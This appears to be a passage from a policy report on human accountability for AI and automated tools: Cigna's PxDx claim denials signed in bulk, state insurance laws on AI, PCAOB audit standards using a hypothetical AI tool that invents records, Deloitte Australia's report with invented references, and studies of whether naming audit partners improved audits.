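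The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, lists licensing the software itself among several long-term options. An AI system would pass an FDA evaluation, complete a supervised "digital residency" and then remain subject to enforcement by the state's licensing division. Washington's medical commission, by contrast, is drafting a policy that only humans can hold a licence.

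In March 2026 Roxanne Tyroch submitted a resolution, *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, to the AMA's section for doctors in private practice. She asked the AMA to draft model laws that would stop AI from replacing a physician in prescribing or managing care, and would prohibit the Federation from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The demand about licences is partly misdirected, because the Federation does not license anyone. State legislatures decide who can hold a licence, and they could create one for AI whatever the Federation recommends.

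The AMA's existing policy is that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for the system's failures, and that they must accept this liability and carry suitable insurance. Utah's contract also places most of the responsibility on the developer. Tyroch's resolution would still forbid the pilot's later stages, because a developer's ability to compensate an injured patient does not replace a doctor who might have refused the prescription.

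## Insurance doctors who signed denials in bulk

In early 2022 the health insurer Cigna sent Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor it insured, a letter refusing to pay $350 for a blood test because the test was "not medically necessary". Cheryl Dopke, a Cigna medical director (a doctor whom an insurer employs to review claims), had signed the letter. She denied about 60,000 claims in one month that year, according to internal records that ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and its partner The Capitol Forum described in 2023.

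In these denials, software called PxDx picked the claims to refuse, and a doctor's signature made each refusal a medical decision. The case matters because of that sign-off, even though PxDx is not a language model and cannot hallucinate.

### How PxDx works

PxDx stands for "procedure to diagnosis". Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, and his team at Cigna built the system more than a decade ago around a list of tests and the illnesses that justify each one.

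1. A doctor treats a patient and bills Cigna, giving one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
2. Software compares the two codes with the list.
3. If they match, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If they don't, the claim joins a batch that goes to a medical director, who signs the denials electronically.

One former Cigna doctor, describing how doctors signed denials, told ProPublica that it takes "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". The records show that doctors signed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Three doctors signed most of them. Dopke signed 121,000, and two colleagues signed more than 80,000 and 63,000.

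Before PxDx, a nurse and then a doctor reviewed a claim before Cigna refused it. This review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often paid small claims without one. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that doing so would lead it to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. The savings, about $135 per claim, would not have covered the cost of the earlier review process. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

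### Why a doctor had to sign

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine the patient's records, read the coverage policy and use their expertise. California's rule, which long predates its law on AI, allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary.

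Van Terheyden's case shows that a list of codes can miss the medical reason for a test. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer then read the file and found the test justified. Cigna paid more than seven months after the test.

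Cigna later argued in court that PxDx allows its medical directors to review claims and approve or deny them, so a doctor does make each decision. But Muney told ProPublica that PxDx cases are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse". Two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic facts about the patient, such as race and gender. If they are right, the doctors had too little information to judge the claims, even with more time.

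A former executive who helped conceive the program said colleagues thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator said medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping the output of the matching software" would have trouble complying with state law.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna calls the reporting a gross mischaracterization. It describes PxDx as "simple sorting technology" that speeds up payment and uses no AI, machine learning or algorithms. The system covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it screens. PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna claims. The treating doctor can appeal a denied claim or resubmit it with a different diagnosis code.

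Cigna also stresses that the patient has already received the care. It says most patients pay nothing extra because doctors in its network should not bill them for a refused claim. According to the company, savings go to the employers and other clients who fund the plans, medical directors have no incentive to deny claims, and Medicare, the federal programme for older people, uses a similar process. Cigna says a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*.

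Much of this is compatible with ProPublica's figures. If Cigna refused 6% of screened claims in early 2022, its 300,000 denials imply that it screened about five million. Cigna is right that matching codes is not AI. But it also says PxDx is not an algorithm, a claim it repeated in court (Cigna, 2025). That is harder to accept, because a fixed procedure for comparing codes with a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense.

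The comparison with Medicare is weaker. ProPublica reports that Medicare's system blocks wrongly coded claims but does not reject them on medical grounds. If a PxDx mismatch is only a coding problem, Cigna could return the claim for correction without having a doctor declare the test unnecessary.

### A day's work at 1.2 seconds

Cigna's own records provide a rough benchmark for how long a real review takes. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Cigna allotted four minutes to a prior authorization, a request to approve treatment in advance. Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took, but some of the doctors considered it a limit, and too short for careful work.

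The table assumes eight-hour days and 40 working days in the two months.

| Time per claim | Claims per doctor per day | Full-time doctors needed for 300,000 denials |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 24,000 | About a third of one |
| 1 minute | 480 | 16 |
| 4 minutes | 120 | 63 |

Dopke's 121,000 denials come to about 3,000 per working day. Each day's denials would have taken her an hour at 1.2 seconds each, or 200 hours at four minutes each. ProPublica reports that testimony in a case involving the insurer Aetna indicated that one medical director could rule on 10,000 cases a year. At her pace, Dopke would have passed that number in four days.

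A vitamin D test raises fewer questions than surgery, so reviewing a claim for one may take less than four minutes. At one minute per claim, the reviews would still have required 16 doctors who did nothing else. Cigna's monthly performance spreadsheet listed more than 70 doctors, who also had other cases to decide.

### A doctor who took longer

Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna until 2022, reviewed cases that nurses had marked for denial, a separate process from PxDx. She told Rucker and Armstrong that she read the records and found serious mistakes. One nurse had listed a mother as the patient when her newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation. Another recommended refusing a neck ultrasound when the injury was to the hip.

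In October 2020 Cigna told Day to raise her productivity score to at least 70% or risk dismissal, but would not explain the score. The reporters multiplied each doctor's cases by the minutes allotted for those cases, then divided by hours worked. This formula, which gives doctors no credit for catching errors, exactly reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors.

Cigna called Day a "disgruntled former employee" and said its doctors are not allowed to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. It denied that the time doctors spend on each case affects their pay, although Day's manager had written in 2019 that the number of cases a doctor completed counted towards raises and bonuses. Emails and a recorded call support much of Day's account, though she is one person with a grievance. She already felt responsible for her decisions, but she was under pressure to check less.

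### What the courts have said

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), by Judge Dale Drozd, let part of the case continue. At this stage, Drozd largely had to assume that the patients' allegations were true.

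The plaintiffs' health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the system. Judge Drozd disagreed, holding that the plans' wording does not let an algorithm decide just because a medical director "pushes the button". He reached the same result under California's physician rule, reasoning that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

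In *Lexos*, the lawyers were held responsible for a brief they had signed without reading. Under Drozd's reasoning, a denial that a doctor signs without reading may not count as a doctor's decision at all. The suit names two Cigna companies but none of the doctors who signed the denials, whereas the medical boards' AI policy focuses on the individual treating physician.

Cigna won other parts of the ruling. Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that covered their care. He also removed Kisting-Leung and two others from the PxDx claims because Cigna showed that none of the three had received a PxDx denial letter. Another patient, Abdulhussein Abbas, left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Of the two who remain, Randall Rentsch brought his state-law claim too late, so the claim under California's physician rule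 now seems to depend on Samantha Dababneh.

Cigna disputes the main facts. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it says that directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't give a different one. If Cigna proves its account, the court will have to decide whether looking at codes and a policy, without the patient's record, is enough.

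That decision is some way off. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the lawyers were coordinating witness interviews with those in a similar suit in Connecticut, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed giving the patients until October 29 to ask to represent a wider class, and setting a March 2027 deadline for the last brief on that question. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027.

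UnitedHealth faces a similar suit in Minnesota over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The patients' families allege the company used these estimates to override doctors and pressed staff to keep stays close to the predicted length. UnitedHealth says the tool helps plan care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law displaces them, but let claims for breach of contract proceed. According to the insurance broker NFP, a Senate committee found that AI-based claims software had contributed to a surge in denials of post-hospital care.

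Government inquiries into PxDx have produced less public detail. In 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a House committee, asked Cigna about the system. According to ProPublica, she cited prior-authorization denials, about 80% of which were overturned, and inferred that PxDx might be making patients pay for care their plans should cover. That inference is uncertain because prior authorization is a different process. The Labor Department also opened an inquiry, which was still under way in April 2024.

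### California's SB 1120 and two later laws

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on medical grounds. A licensed professional must decide whether care is necessary after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024) explains that the law covers AI, algorithms and any "other software tool", and that it applies to reviews before, during and after treatment. Cigna therefore could not avoid the law by arguing that PxDx is not AI or that the patient has already received the care.

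| | California SB 1120 | Arizona HB 2175 | Texas SB 815 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2025 | July 2026 | September 2025 |
| Main rule | A licensed professional decides medical necessity | A physician licensed in the state reviews each denial individually | An automated system may not make a denial, "wholly or partly" |
| Patient's record | The reviewer must consider the patient's history | Not specified | Not specified |
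| Minimum time per case | None | None | None |
| Audit | Regulators may inspect the tool | Not specified | The insurance commissioner may audit and inspect the tool's use |

Arizona's law also requires "independent medical judgment", according to Fox News. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) notes that the law bars a denial that relies solely on another source. Signing 50 denials in ten seconds could hardly count as individual review. Texas still lets insurers use AI for administrative support, the American Medical Association reports. An insurer could argue that flagging a mismatch is only support, while a patient could reply that the insurer is using the flag to make at least part of the decision.

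Seven more states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). But state insurance laws generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work.

According to the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), two departments share the supervision of the state's health plans and insurers, and a wilful breach of the act that governs health plans is a crime. To prove a breach, a regulator would first need evidence that the doctor who signed a denial did not really make the decision.

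### How a regulator could tell review from approval

Time per case is the easiest evidence to collect on whether doctors reviewed denials before signing them. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so a time that short rules out a proper review. A long time is only weak evidence of one, because a doctor can leave a file open while doing something else.

An average of 1.2 seconds per claim can also mislead, because a director who spent a minute on one claim in a batch of 50 and signed the other 49 denials unread would have the same average. A regulator should ask for the time spent on each claim, along with logs that show whether the doctor opened the patient's record. If it inspected only the software, as a narrow reading of California's audit rule might suggest, it would learn how the software selects claims but not what the doctors do afterwards.

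How often doctors overrule the software is also useful evidence. If a director signs 121,000 proposed denials and rejects none, either the software is extraordinarily accurate or the director is not checking it. Appeals can't show which, because few patients appeal and those who do may have the strongest cases. A better test would be to give independent doctors a random sample of denials, with the full records, and count how many of the claims they would have approved.

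Washington now requires insurers to report the percentage of their prior-authorization denials made with help from AI, according to National Law Review. That figure will show how widely insurers use the tools, but it would be more useful alongside the number of cases each doctor signed and the time each case took, which Cigna already tracked in some form in monthly spreadsheets in 2022.

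## Audit regulators: the engagement partner answers for AI-assisted work

Auditors have to write down what they tested, what they found and who reviewed the work, and an outside inspector may read those notes later. Cigna's doctors, by contrast, could deny a claim with an electronic signature and no explanation of what they had read.

A public company prepares its own financial statements, and an accounting firm audits them by testing the figures and giving an opinion on whether they are fairly presented. The engagement partner leads the audit and answers for it, and her team records its tests in working papers. In the United States, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation created by Congress, read the working papers from some of the firm's audits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be*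 (2026) explains that the PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and firms with fewer than 100 public-company clients at least every three years. Firms must also name the engagement partner in a public filing.

The PCAOB has no standard on AI. It relies on general duties that it wrote mostly for people checking other people's work.

### One AI-written working paper

Suppose a company records 12,000 sales in December, and its auditors need to know whether the goods left the warehouse before year-end. An AI tool compares every invoice with the delivery records and drafts a working paper reporting that all 12,000 match. But 40 of the invoices have no delivery record, and the tool has invented one for each.

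The PCAOB's evidence standard, *AS 1105*, requires auditors to gather enough relevant and reliable evidence to support their opinion. The invoices come from the company, so the team must test whether they are accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over them. Haulage firms sent the delivery records to the company electronically. A recent amendment requires auditors to learn where outside information of this kind came from and how the company handled it, then either test whether the company changed it or test the controls over it.

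All of this protects the data that goes into the tool. Even if the invoices and delivery records were perfect, the 40 invented matches would still be in the paper. CalCPA, California's society of accountants, describes the amendment as covering any information that auditors obtain or process with technology-based tools, but the new paragraph applies only to outside information that the company supplies. The tool's output still has to meet the general test of reliability, but auditors have to resolve doubts about it only if they have them.

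A companion amendment to AS 2301, the standard on responding to risks, covers items that software flags. According to CalCPA, auditors must investigate whether those items point to errors in the accounts or weak controls. Here the tool flagged nothing, so the team has nothing to investigate under the amendment.

Both amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. The PCAOB adopted them to reduce the risk that auditors who use software to analyse data will sign off without enough evidence. They cover such software in general, and CalCPA notes that they do not specifically address AI.

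AS 1105 allows testing all 12,000 sales instead of a sample where a procedure "can be automated effectively", but it also states that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. A team member who rechecked 60 invoices at random would have about an 82% chance of missing all 40 false matches. A much better check would be to have the tool list a record number for every match, then look up all 12,000 numbers in the original file with an ordinary database search, which cannot invent a record.

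PCAOB's *AS 1000* sets out the auditor's general duty of due professional care, which includes professional skepticism. Auditors must question the evidence and not settle for anything "less than persuasive". They must also consider their own potential bias, which presumably includes automation bias, although the standard does not mention it. A skeptical auditor might be suspicious of 12,000 matches out of 12,000, because real records rarely match perfectly.

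### What the partner has to read

The PCAOB's supervision standard, *AS 1201*, makes the engagement partner responsible for the whole audit. She can ask senior team members to help her supervise, but their help "does not replace or reduce" her responsibility.

The engagement partner does not have to read every working paper, but she must review enough of them to determine that the audit went as planned, that the significant judgments were appropriate and that the evidence supports the opinion. A large audit produces far more paper than she could check herself, so under the standard the team shares the checking and she remains responsible. The lawyers in *Lexos*, by contrast, had one brief to read and no formal system of review to rely on.

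| Person | Duty | How the 40 false matches could get past them |
|---|---|---|
| Team member who runs the tool | Obtain reliable evidence | Tests the data going in but not the result |
| Supervisor | Evaluate whether the work met its objective and supports the conclusion | Reads a complete-looking paper without opening the delivery records |
| Engagement partner | Review significant findings and judgments | The paper reports no problems, so she may never open it |
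| PCAOB inspector | Read papers from selected audits | May select another audit, or other papers from this one |

The standard also ties the amount of supervision to the risk of error in the accounts and to the "knowledge, skill, and ability" of each team member. An AI tool is not a team member, so a supervisor who follows the wording might review the paper lightly because a capable colleague ran the tool, even if the tool is unreliable. If the company has a reason to inflate its December sales, the risk of error would justify closer review, and a careful supervisor would give that risk more weight than the colleague's ability.

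### What the papers show afterwards

The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires working papers to show who did the work, who reviewed it and when, with enough detail for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand what the team did and concluded. The firm has 14 days after releasing its report to assemble the final set, after which it may add to the papers but not delete anything. If a gap is found later, the auditors cannot fill it with an oral explanation alone.

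It is not obvious how to apply the requirement to record who did the work when an AI tool drafts a workpaper. The natural answer is to name the person who ran the tool, but an inspector would learn little from that name about how the tool reached its results. CalCPA says that under the parallel standard for private-company audits, it is not enough to note that the team used an AI tool. An outside auditor would need to understand what the tool did and how the team judged its output.

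A reviewer's dated sign-off can also be a formality. It proves that she signed, but the standard does not require a record of how long she spent or which files she opened. When auditors inspect documents, however, their working papers should identify which ones. An inspector can then ask for the delivery record behind a particular invoice and find that it does not exist. This is a better safeguard than a signature, and courts have nothing quite like it for legal briefs.

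### From memo drafting to whole ledgers

In July 2024 the PCAOB's staff published a report on generative AI, based on conversations with firms and others (PCAOB, *All Resources Updates*). According to CalCPA's summary, firms were using generative AI mainly for administration and research, such as drafting memos and summarising accounting policies, and had barely begun to use it for testing the accounts. They largely believed that the existing standards did not prevent them from using it. The PCAOB never formally confirmed this, so a firm that relies on that belief cannot be sure that inspectors will agree.

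The report describes an early stage of AI use in auditing. In a November 2025 speech, PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), a board member described firms that used AI to assess every journal entry (an individual record in a company's books) and accused the PCAOB of lagging behind. A week later, board member Christina Ho called for "clear principle-based guidance" on how firms should validate and document AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025).

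George Botic, then acting chair, was more worried about the auditors themselves. In PCAOB's *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, he suggested that "human-in-the-lead" might be a better aim than a human in the loop, and warned that AI could weaken auditors' skepticism. He cited a study in which university students using language models put in less mental effort but reasoned less well than those using ordinary search. The study is only weak evidence about auditors, who can lose their licences for poor work. He also pointed out that employees can now fake receipts with an image generator. AS 1105 does not require auditors to be experts in spotting forgeries, and a tool that checks receipts against expense claims will report no problem if both are fake but match.

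### A new chair and still no AI standard

Demetrios (Jim) Logothetis, who became chair of the PCAOB in early 2026, thinks AI will make accounting stronger but can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*). In June, the board asked the public for the first time which standards and research it should work on (PCAOB, 2026). In its request, the board called data and technology, including AI, "a critical emerging issue" (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*).

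The board received 33 comments. Going Concern's *Firms (and Some Guy Obsessed With China) Have Weighed in* quotes those from the four largest firms, which all wanted the board to address AI but did not want a detailed AI standard soon. PwC thought AI should be the board's "foremost priority" but asked for guidance first. EY warned that premature rules could hinder innovation. Deloitte proposed starting with practical guidance and changing the standards later, in step with international ones. PwC and KPMG both suggested an AI task force.

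Their argument is somewhat persuasive, since a rule written around the tools of 2024 would have dealt mostly with memo drafting. It also suits the firms, which would learn from staff guidance what inspectors expect without taking on new duties that a regulator could punish them for breaching.

The board updated its agenda around October 1 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*). By November it had five active standard-setting projects, none of them specifically about AI (PCAOB, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*). One of them, on fraud, may take account of new technology. A separate research project on how auditors and companies use technology could lead to a standard, guidance or more research.

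The staff also plan guidance on the use of "super intelligence" by companies and their auditors. The agenda does not define the term, but it appears next to data analytics and automation in a list of technologies already in use, so it seems to mean AI in general. The guidance has no publication date.

In the meantime, firms can ask the staff questions through a consultation process that the PCAOB (2026) opened in June. The staff give informal views and do not plan to publish the requests, although they may publish guidance on common questions. A firm that asks whether its AI working papers are adequate could therefore get an answer that its competitors do not see.

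### Are inspectors making the rules?

MindBridge, which sells AI software for audits, complains that inspectors are applying "their own interpretive judgment" to audits that use such tools because the PCAOB has issued no authoritative guidance. It argues that this makes inspections inconsistent. If that is right, a firm may not learn what it should have documented until an inspector criticises it.

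The best available account of what inspectors have criticised comes from CalCPA, which says that recent inspection reports fault firms that used AI to pick out unusual journal entries without documenting how they set up the algorithm, what data it used or how they handled false alarms. A firm could therefore be at fault even if the AI picked out the right entries. CalCPA also reports that a board member fears inspectors might make firms "turn over every rock" in documenting a model, so that defending an AI test would cost more than testing a sample by hand.

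The criticisms do not look like new rules. An outside auditor cannot understand a test without knowing what the software was looking for, and AS 1215 would require the same explanation if a person had picked the entries. The complaint is stronger about how much detail firms must record. A firm can describe the settings of a simple filter in a paragraph, but no one can describe a large language model that briefly. The standard does not specify whether a record of the prompt, the model version and some test results would be enough.

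Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that RSM, a mid-sized firm, asked the PCAOB to focus on whether auditors used sound judgment rather than on "documentation formalities". Some paperwork is surely trivial, but when AI writes a workpaper, the record of what someone checked may be the only evidence that anyone exercised judgment, because a well-written workpaper looks the same whether or not a person tested it.

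The PCAOB is moving in roughly the direction RSM wants. *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback* (Ho, 2026) describes a draft plan that would focus inspections on firms' systems of quality control. MindBridge expects reviews of individual audits to become mainly a way to test those systems. This could work well for AI, since a firm may use one faulty tool in hundreds of audits, and an inspector who examines the tool could find the fault without having to find it in each audit. It would work badly if inspectors read the firm's AI policy but opened few working papers, because a policy doesn't always prevent AI errors, and the Texas law firm in *Lexos* had one.

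CLS Blue Sky Blog raises the opposite concern to MindBridge's, that the inspection programme is under pressure to "turn a blind eye" to the largest firms. Both complaints could be right, since inspectors could be too strict about the records of an AI test and still too lenient about what the audit missed.

### Britain's Financial Reporting Council

Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has published more about AI than the PCAOB, though it too has no separate AI standard. In June 2025 it issued guidance that uses a hypothetical AI tool as an example and advises firms on what to document. On the same day it published a review of how the country's six largest audit firms approve automated tools, including those that use AI.

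The firms had procedures for approving a tool before auditors used it, but no formal way of monitoring whether the tools made audits better or worse. Some counted how many teams used a tool, largely to manage their software licences.

That gap matters to the engagement partner, who may reasonably take her firm's approval of the tool as a sign that she can rely on it. If nobody measures how often the tool is wrong on real audits, the approval is based only on tests done before its release, and she has no error rate to help her decide how closely the team should check its output. Mock jurors who judged radiologists found such rates useful, and they would be more useful to a partner because she can still act on them.

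The British standard on managing audit quality also gives the partner overall responsibility, and its explanatory notes list automation bias among the things that can weaken an auditor's skepticism. AS 1000 refers to bias only in general terms, so American auditors have to infer that this includes automation bias.

The FRC has since issued guidance on generative AI and on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps with little human direction. Agents are harder to review because an early mistake can affect everything that follows. If an agent takes ten steps, each with an independent 2% chance of error, about 18% of its runs will contain at least one error. A partner who sees only the finished paper cannot tell which step went wrong, so the working papers also need to include the agent's intermediate results.

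### Deloitte Australia's invented references

The best-known AI error at a large audit firm happened in advisory work. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He found up to 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a court judgment, and alerted the press.

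Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI language model. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed. Neither Deloitte nor the department appears to have publicly named anyone who should have checked the references.

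Rudge noticed that the new version sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones. He inferred that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. If he is right, correcting the references improved the report's appearance more than its reasoning, and a partial refund was a mild consequence.

It makes sense that Deloitte paid, because it sold the report under its own name and could easily have had someone look up the references. But the refund was a settlement with an unhappy client and doesn't show how a regulator would treat a partner. The report was not an audit, so audit standards did not apply to it and no audit inspector would read the files behind it.

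Rudge could find the errors because the references were in a public document and he happened to know the supposed author's work. Audit working papers are confidential. If the same model had generated 40 fake delivery records in an audit, no outside expert would have come across them by chance, and investors would have seen only the firm's opinion.

### No public penalty over an actual audit

As of early December 2026, no audit regulator appears to have publicly penalised a firm or a partner over AI output in an audit. The closest examples are the inspection findings that CalCPA describes. In such findings, inspectors criticise a firm's work on an audit, but the findings are not themselves penalties, and the PCAOB's public reports do not name the partner or the client.

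The absence of cases is weak evidence that partners are checking. Contested PCAOB disciplinary cases usually stay confidential until they are over, which can take years. Most audits covered by the new technology amendments will not finish until early 2027, and inspectors will read the audit papers after that. Even then, an inspector who finds a false match may record it as poor evidence without mentioning that a machine produced it, much as a medical board may record an AI error as poor care.

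The first case may well follow a company's collapse, because regulators and investors' lawyers then review the working papers to see what the auditors missed. Firms must keep those papers for seven years, so an unchecked AI-generated paper from a 2026 audit could still be found in 2033.

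## Did audits improve when the partner had to be named?

Investors in Britain and the United States once rarely knew which engagement partner had led an audit, because the audit report gave only the firm's name. For financial years ending in April 2009 or later, Britain has required partners to sign the report in their own names. Since January 2017, American firms have had to file the partner's name in a public database run by the PCAOB. Researchers have compared audits before and after each reform. Although people did these audits rather than AI tools, the reforms are a rare real-world test of whether naming an accountable person improves the work.

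### A signature in Britain, a form in the United States

The PCAOB also considered a signature when it raised the subject in 2009, arguing that "the act of signing itself" could make partners feel more accountable. As Cunningham, Li and colleagues recount in *What's in a Name?* (2019), the large accounting firms replied that partners already had strong reasons to protect their reputations, and that naming them in the audit report would expose them to more lawsuits. After six years the PCAOB settled on Rule 3211, which requires firms to name the partner in a separate document, Form AP. The firm usually has 35 days to file it after the audit report first appears in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB. The partner still signs only the firm's name. Steven Harris, a board member, accepted the compromise but had wanted partners to sign "as opposed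 to simply being identified in a newly developed form".

Neither reform moved liability from the firm to the partner. British partners sign on the firm's behalf, and the Companies Act does not add to their civil liability. The PCAOB explained in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016) that its new requirements "do not change the performance obligations of the auditor". Investors could sue the firm before and after each reform, so both reforms nearly isolate the effect of naming the partner.

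### How a name might help or harm an audit

The PCAOB expected naming the partner to improve audits in two ways. A partner whose reputation is at stake may supervise her team more closely and question the company's managers harder. Over time, investors could also see which partners' clients had to correct their accounts, and the directors who choose an auditor could avoid those partners. PCAOB inspectors had found that audit quality varied between partners at the same firm, and they already used a partner's history when choosing which audits to inspect.

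A partner's record is hard to interpret, however. The accounting scholar William Kinney pointed out that a firm may give its riskiest clients to its best partners. An investor who judged partners only by how many of their clients' accounts were corrected might then avoid the best ones.

Naming could even make audits worse. *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, by Deng, Kim and Ye, presents a theoretical model in which the names help other employers spot talented partners. A firm that wants to hold back their careers may then match partners with less suitable clients, which would lower audit quality. PwC worried in 2009 that partners who feared personal liability would order unnecessary work instead of using their judgment.

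### Better results in Britain, no change in the Netherlands

In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) compared British audits in the last year before the signature rule with those in the first year after it. They used companies in the United States and other European countries for comparison.

Outsiders cannot observe audit quality directly, so researchers estimate it from company accounts, most often by measuring abnormal accruals. Accruals are entries that make a company's profit differ from the cash it received, such as an estimate of how many customers will never pay. A statistical model predicts how large accruals should be, and the abnormal part is the difference between the actual and predicted amounts. A large difference can mean that managers manipulated the profit and the auditor let them.

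After the British rule took effect, abnormal accruals fell and companies became less likely to meet earnings thresholds, which managers often try to reach by adjusting the accounts. Auditors also issued more qualified reports, stating reservations about the accounts. In one test with 2,104 observations, abnormal accruals fell by 0.041 more in Britain than in the comparison group. Researchers normally measure accruals as a share of a company's assets, so this is a large effect, about 4% of assets. Recorded audit fees rose only slightly, from $475,900 to $477,000, but the rise was statistically significant after adjusting for differences between clients and auditors.

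Carcello and Li acknowledged that the signature might not be the cause. Britain introduced several other audit and reporting reforms at the same time, and the data came from the period of the financial crisis. Comparing British companies with foreign ones can remove the effects of the crisis if it hit both groups equally, but it cannot separate the effect of the signature from the effects of the other British reforms. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information Environment* (2017) has the same problem. It found that the number of analysts following British companies increased after the rule, relative to companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands.

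The Netherlands required partner signatures before Britain did. In *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) used Britain as the comparison. They found no substantial change in several measures of audit quality, and further tests suggested that they had not missed an economically important effect. They speculated that Dutch partners were already accountable enough and their audits already good.

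### Would American audits have improved anyway?

Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees rose and auditors finished sooner in the first year of Form AP. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2018 version of the study compared companies only with themselves a year earlier, so anything else that changed in 2017 could have produced the same result.

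Researchers deal with this problem using a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the change in the group that the rule affects, then subtract the change in a similar group that it does not affect. The numbers in this made-up example are serious errors per 100 audits.

| Group | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners whose names become public | 10 | 7 | −3 |
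| Partners whose names were already public | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −1 |

The rule prevented an estimated one error per 100 audits. A simple before-and-after comparison would give three, but two of those errors would probably have disappeared anyway. The estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers cannot prove this, but they can check whether the groups were changing at the same rate before the rule took effect.

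Cunningham and colleagues applied this method to Form AP. They took companies whose auditors reported between January 31 and June 29, 2017, and compared each with itself a year earlier. Depending on the measure, they had between 2,203 and 3,226 companies. They then used three comparison groups:

- Large American companies that had already named the partner in annual meeting materials on their websites. The researchers searched the sites of the S&P 1500, an index of 1,500 American companies, and found 167 that had done so in 2016.
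- American companies whose auditors reported in the seven months before the rule took effect.
- British companies, whose partners had been signing since 2009.

The table shows their main results. The British group was not part of the test on internal controls, the systems a company uses to keep its accounts accurate.

| Measure | Compared with the year before | After subtracting the change in a comparison group |
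|---|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals | Improved | No significant effect |
| Estimated likelihood of misstated accounts | Improved | No significant effect |
| Likely wrong opinions on internal controls | Got worse | No significant effect |
| Fees | Rose | Rose about 4% against companies that had already named the partner; no significant effect against the others |

They also tried six other measures and found a significant effect on only one: companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner. Accruals did improve at some companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits, where a partner has most to fear from a bad audit. That pattern is plausible, but the researchers ran dozens of these subgroup tests, and a few will look significant by chance.

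A result that is not statistically significant may only mean that the study was too small to detect an effect. In the comparison with companies that had already named the partner, though, the true effect on accruals plausibly lies between a fall of 0.019 and a rise of 0.014. Even the largest fall in that range is less than half the British one. Form AP may have helped a little, but an improvement as large as the British one looks very unlikely.

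### Few signs that investors use the names

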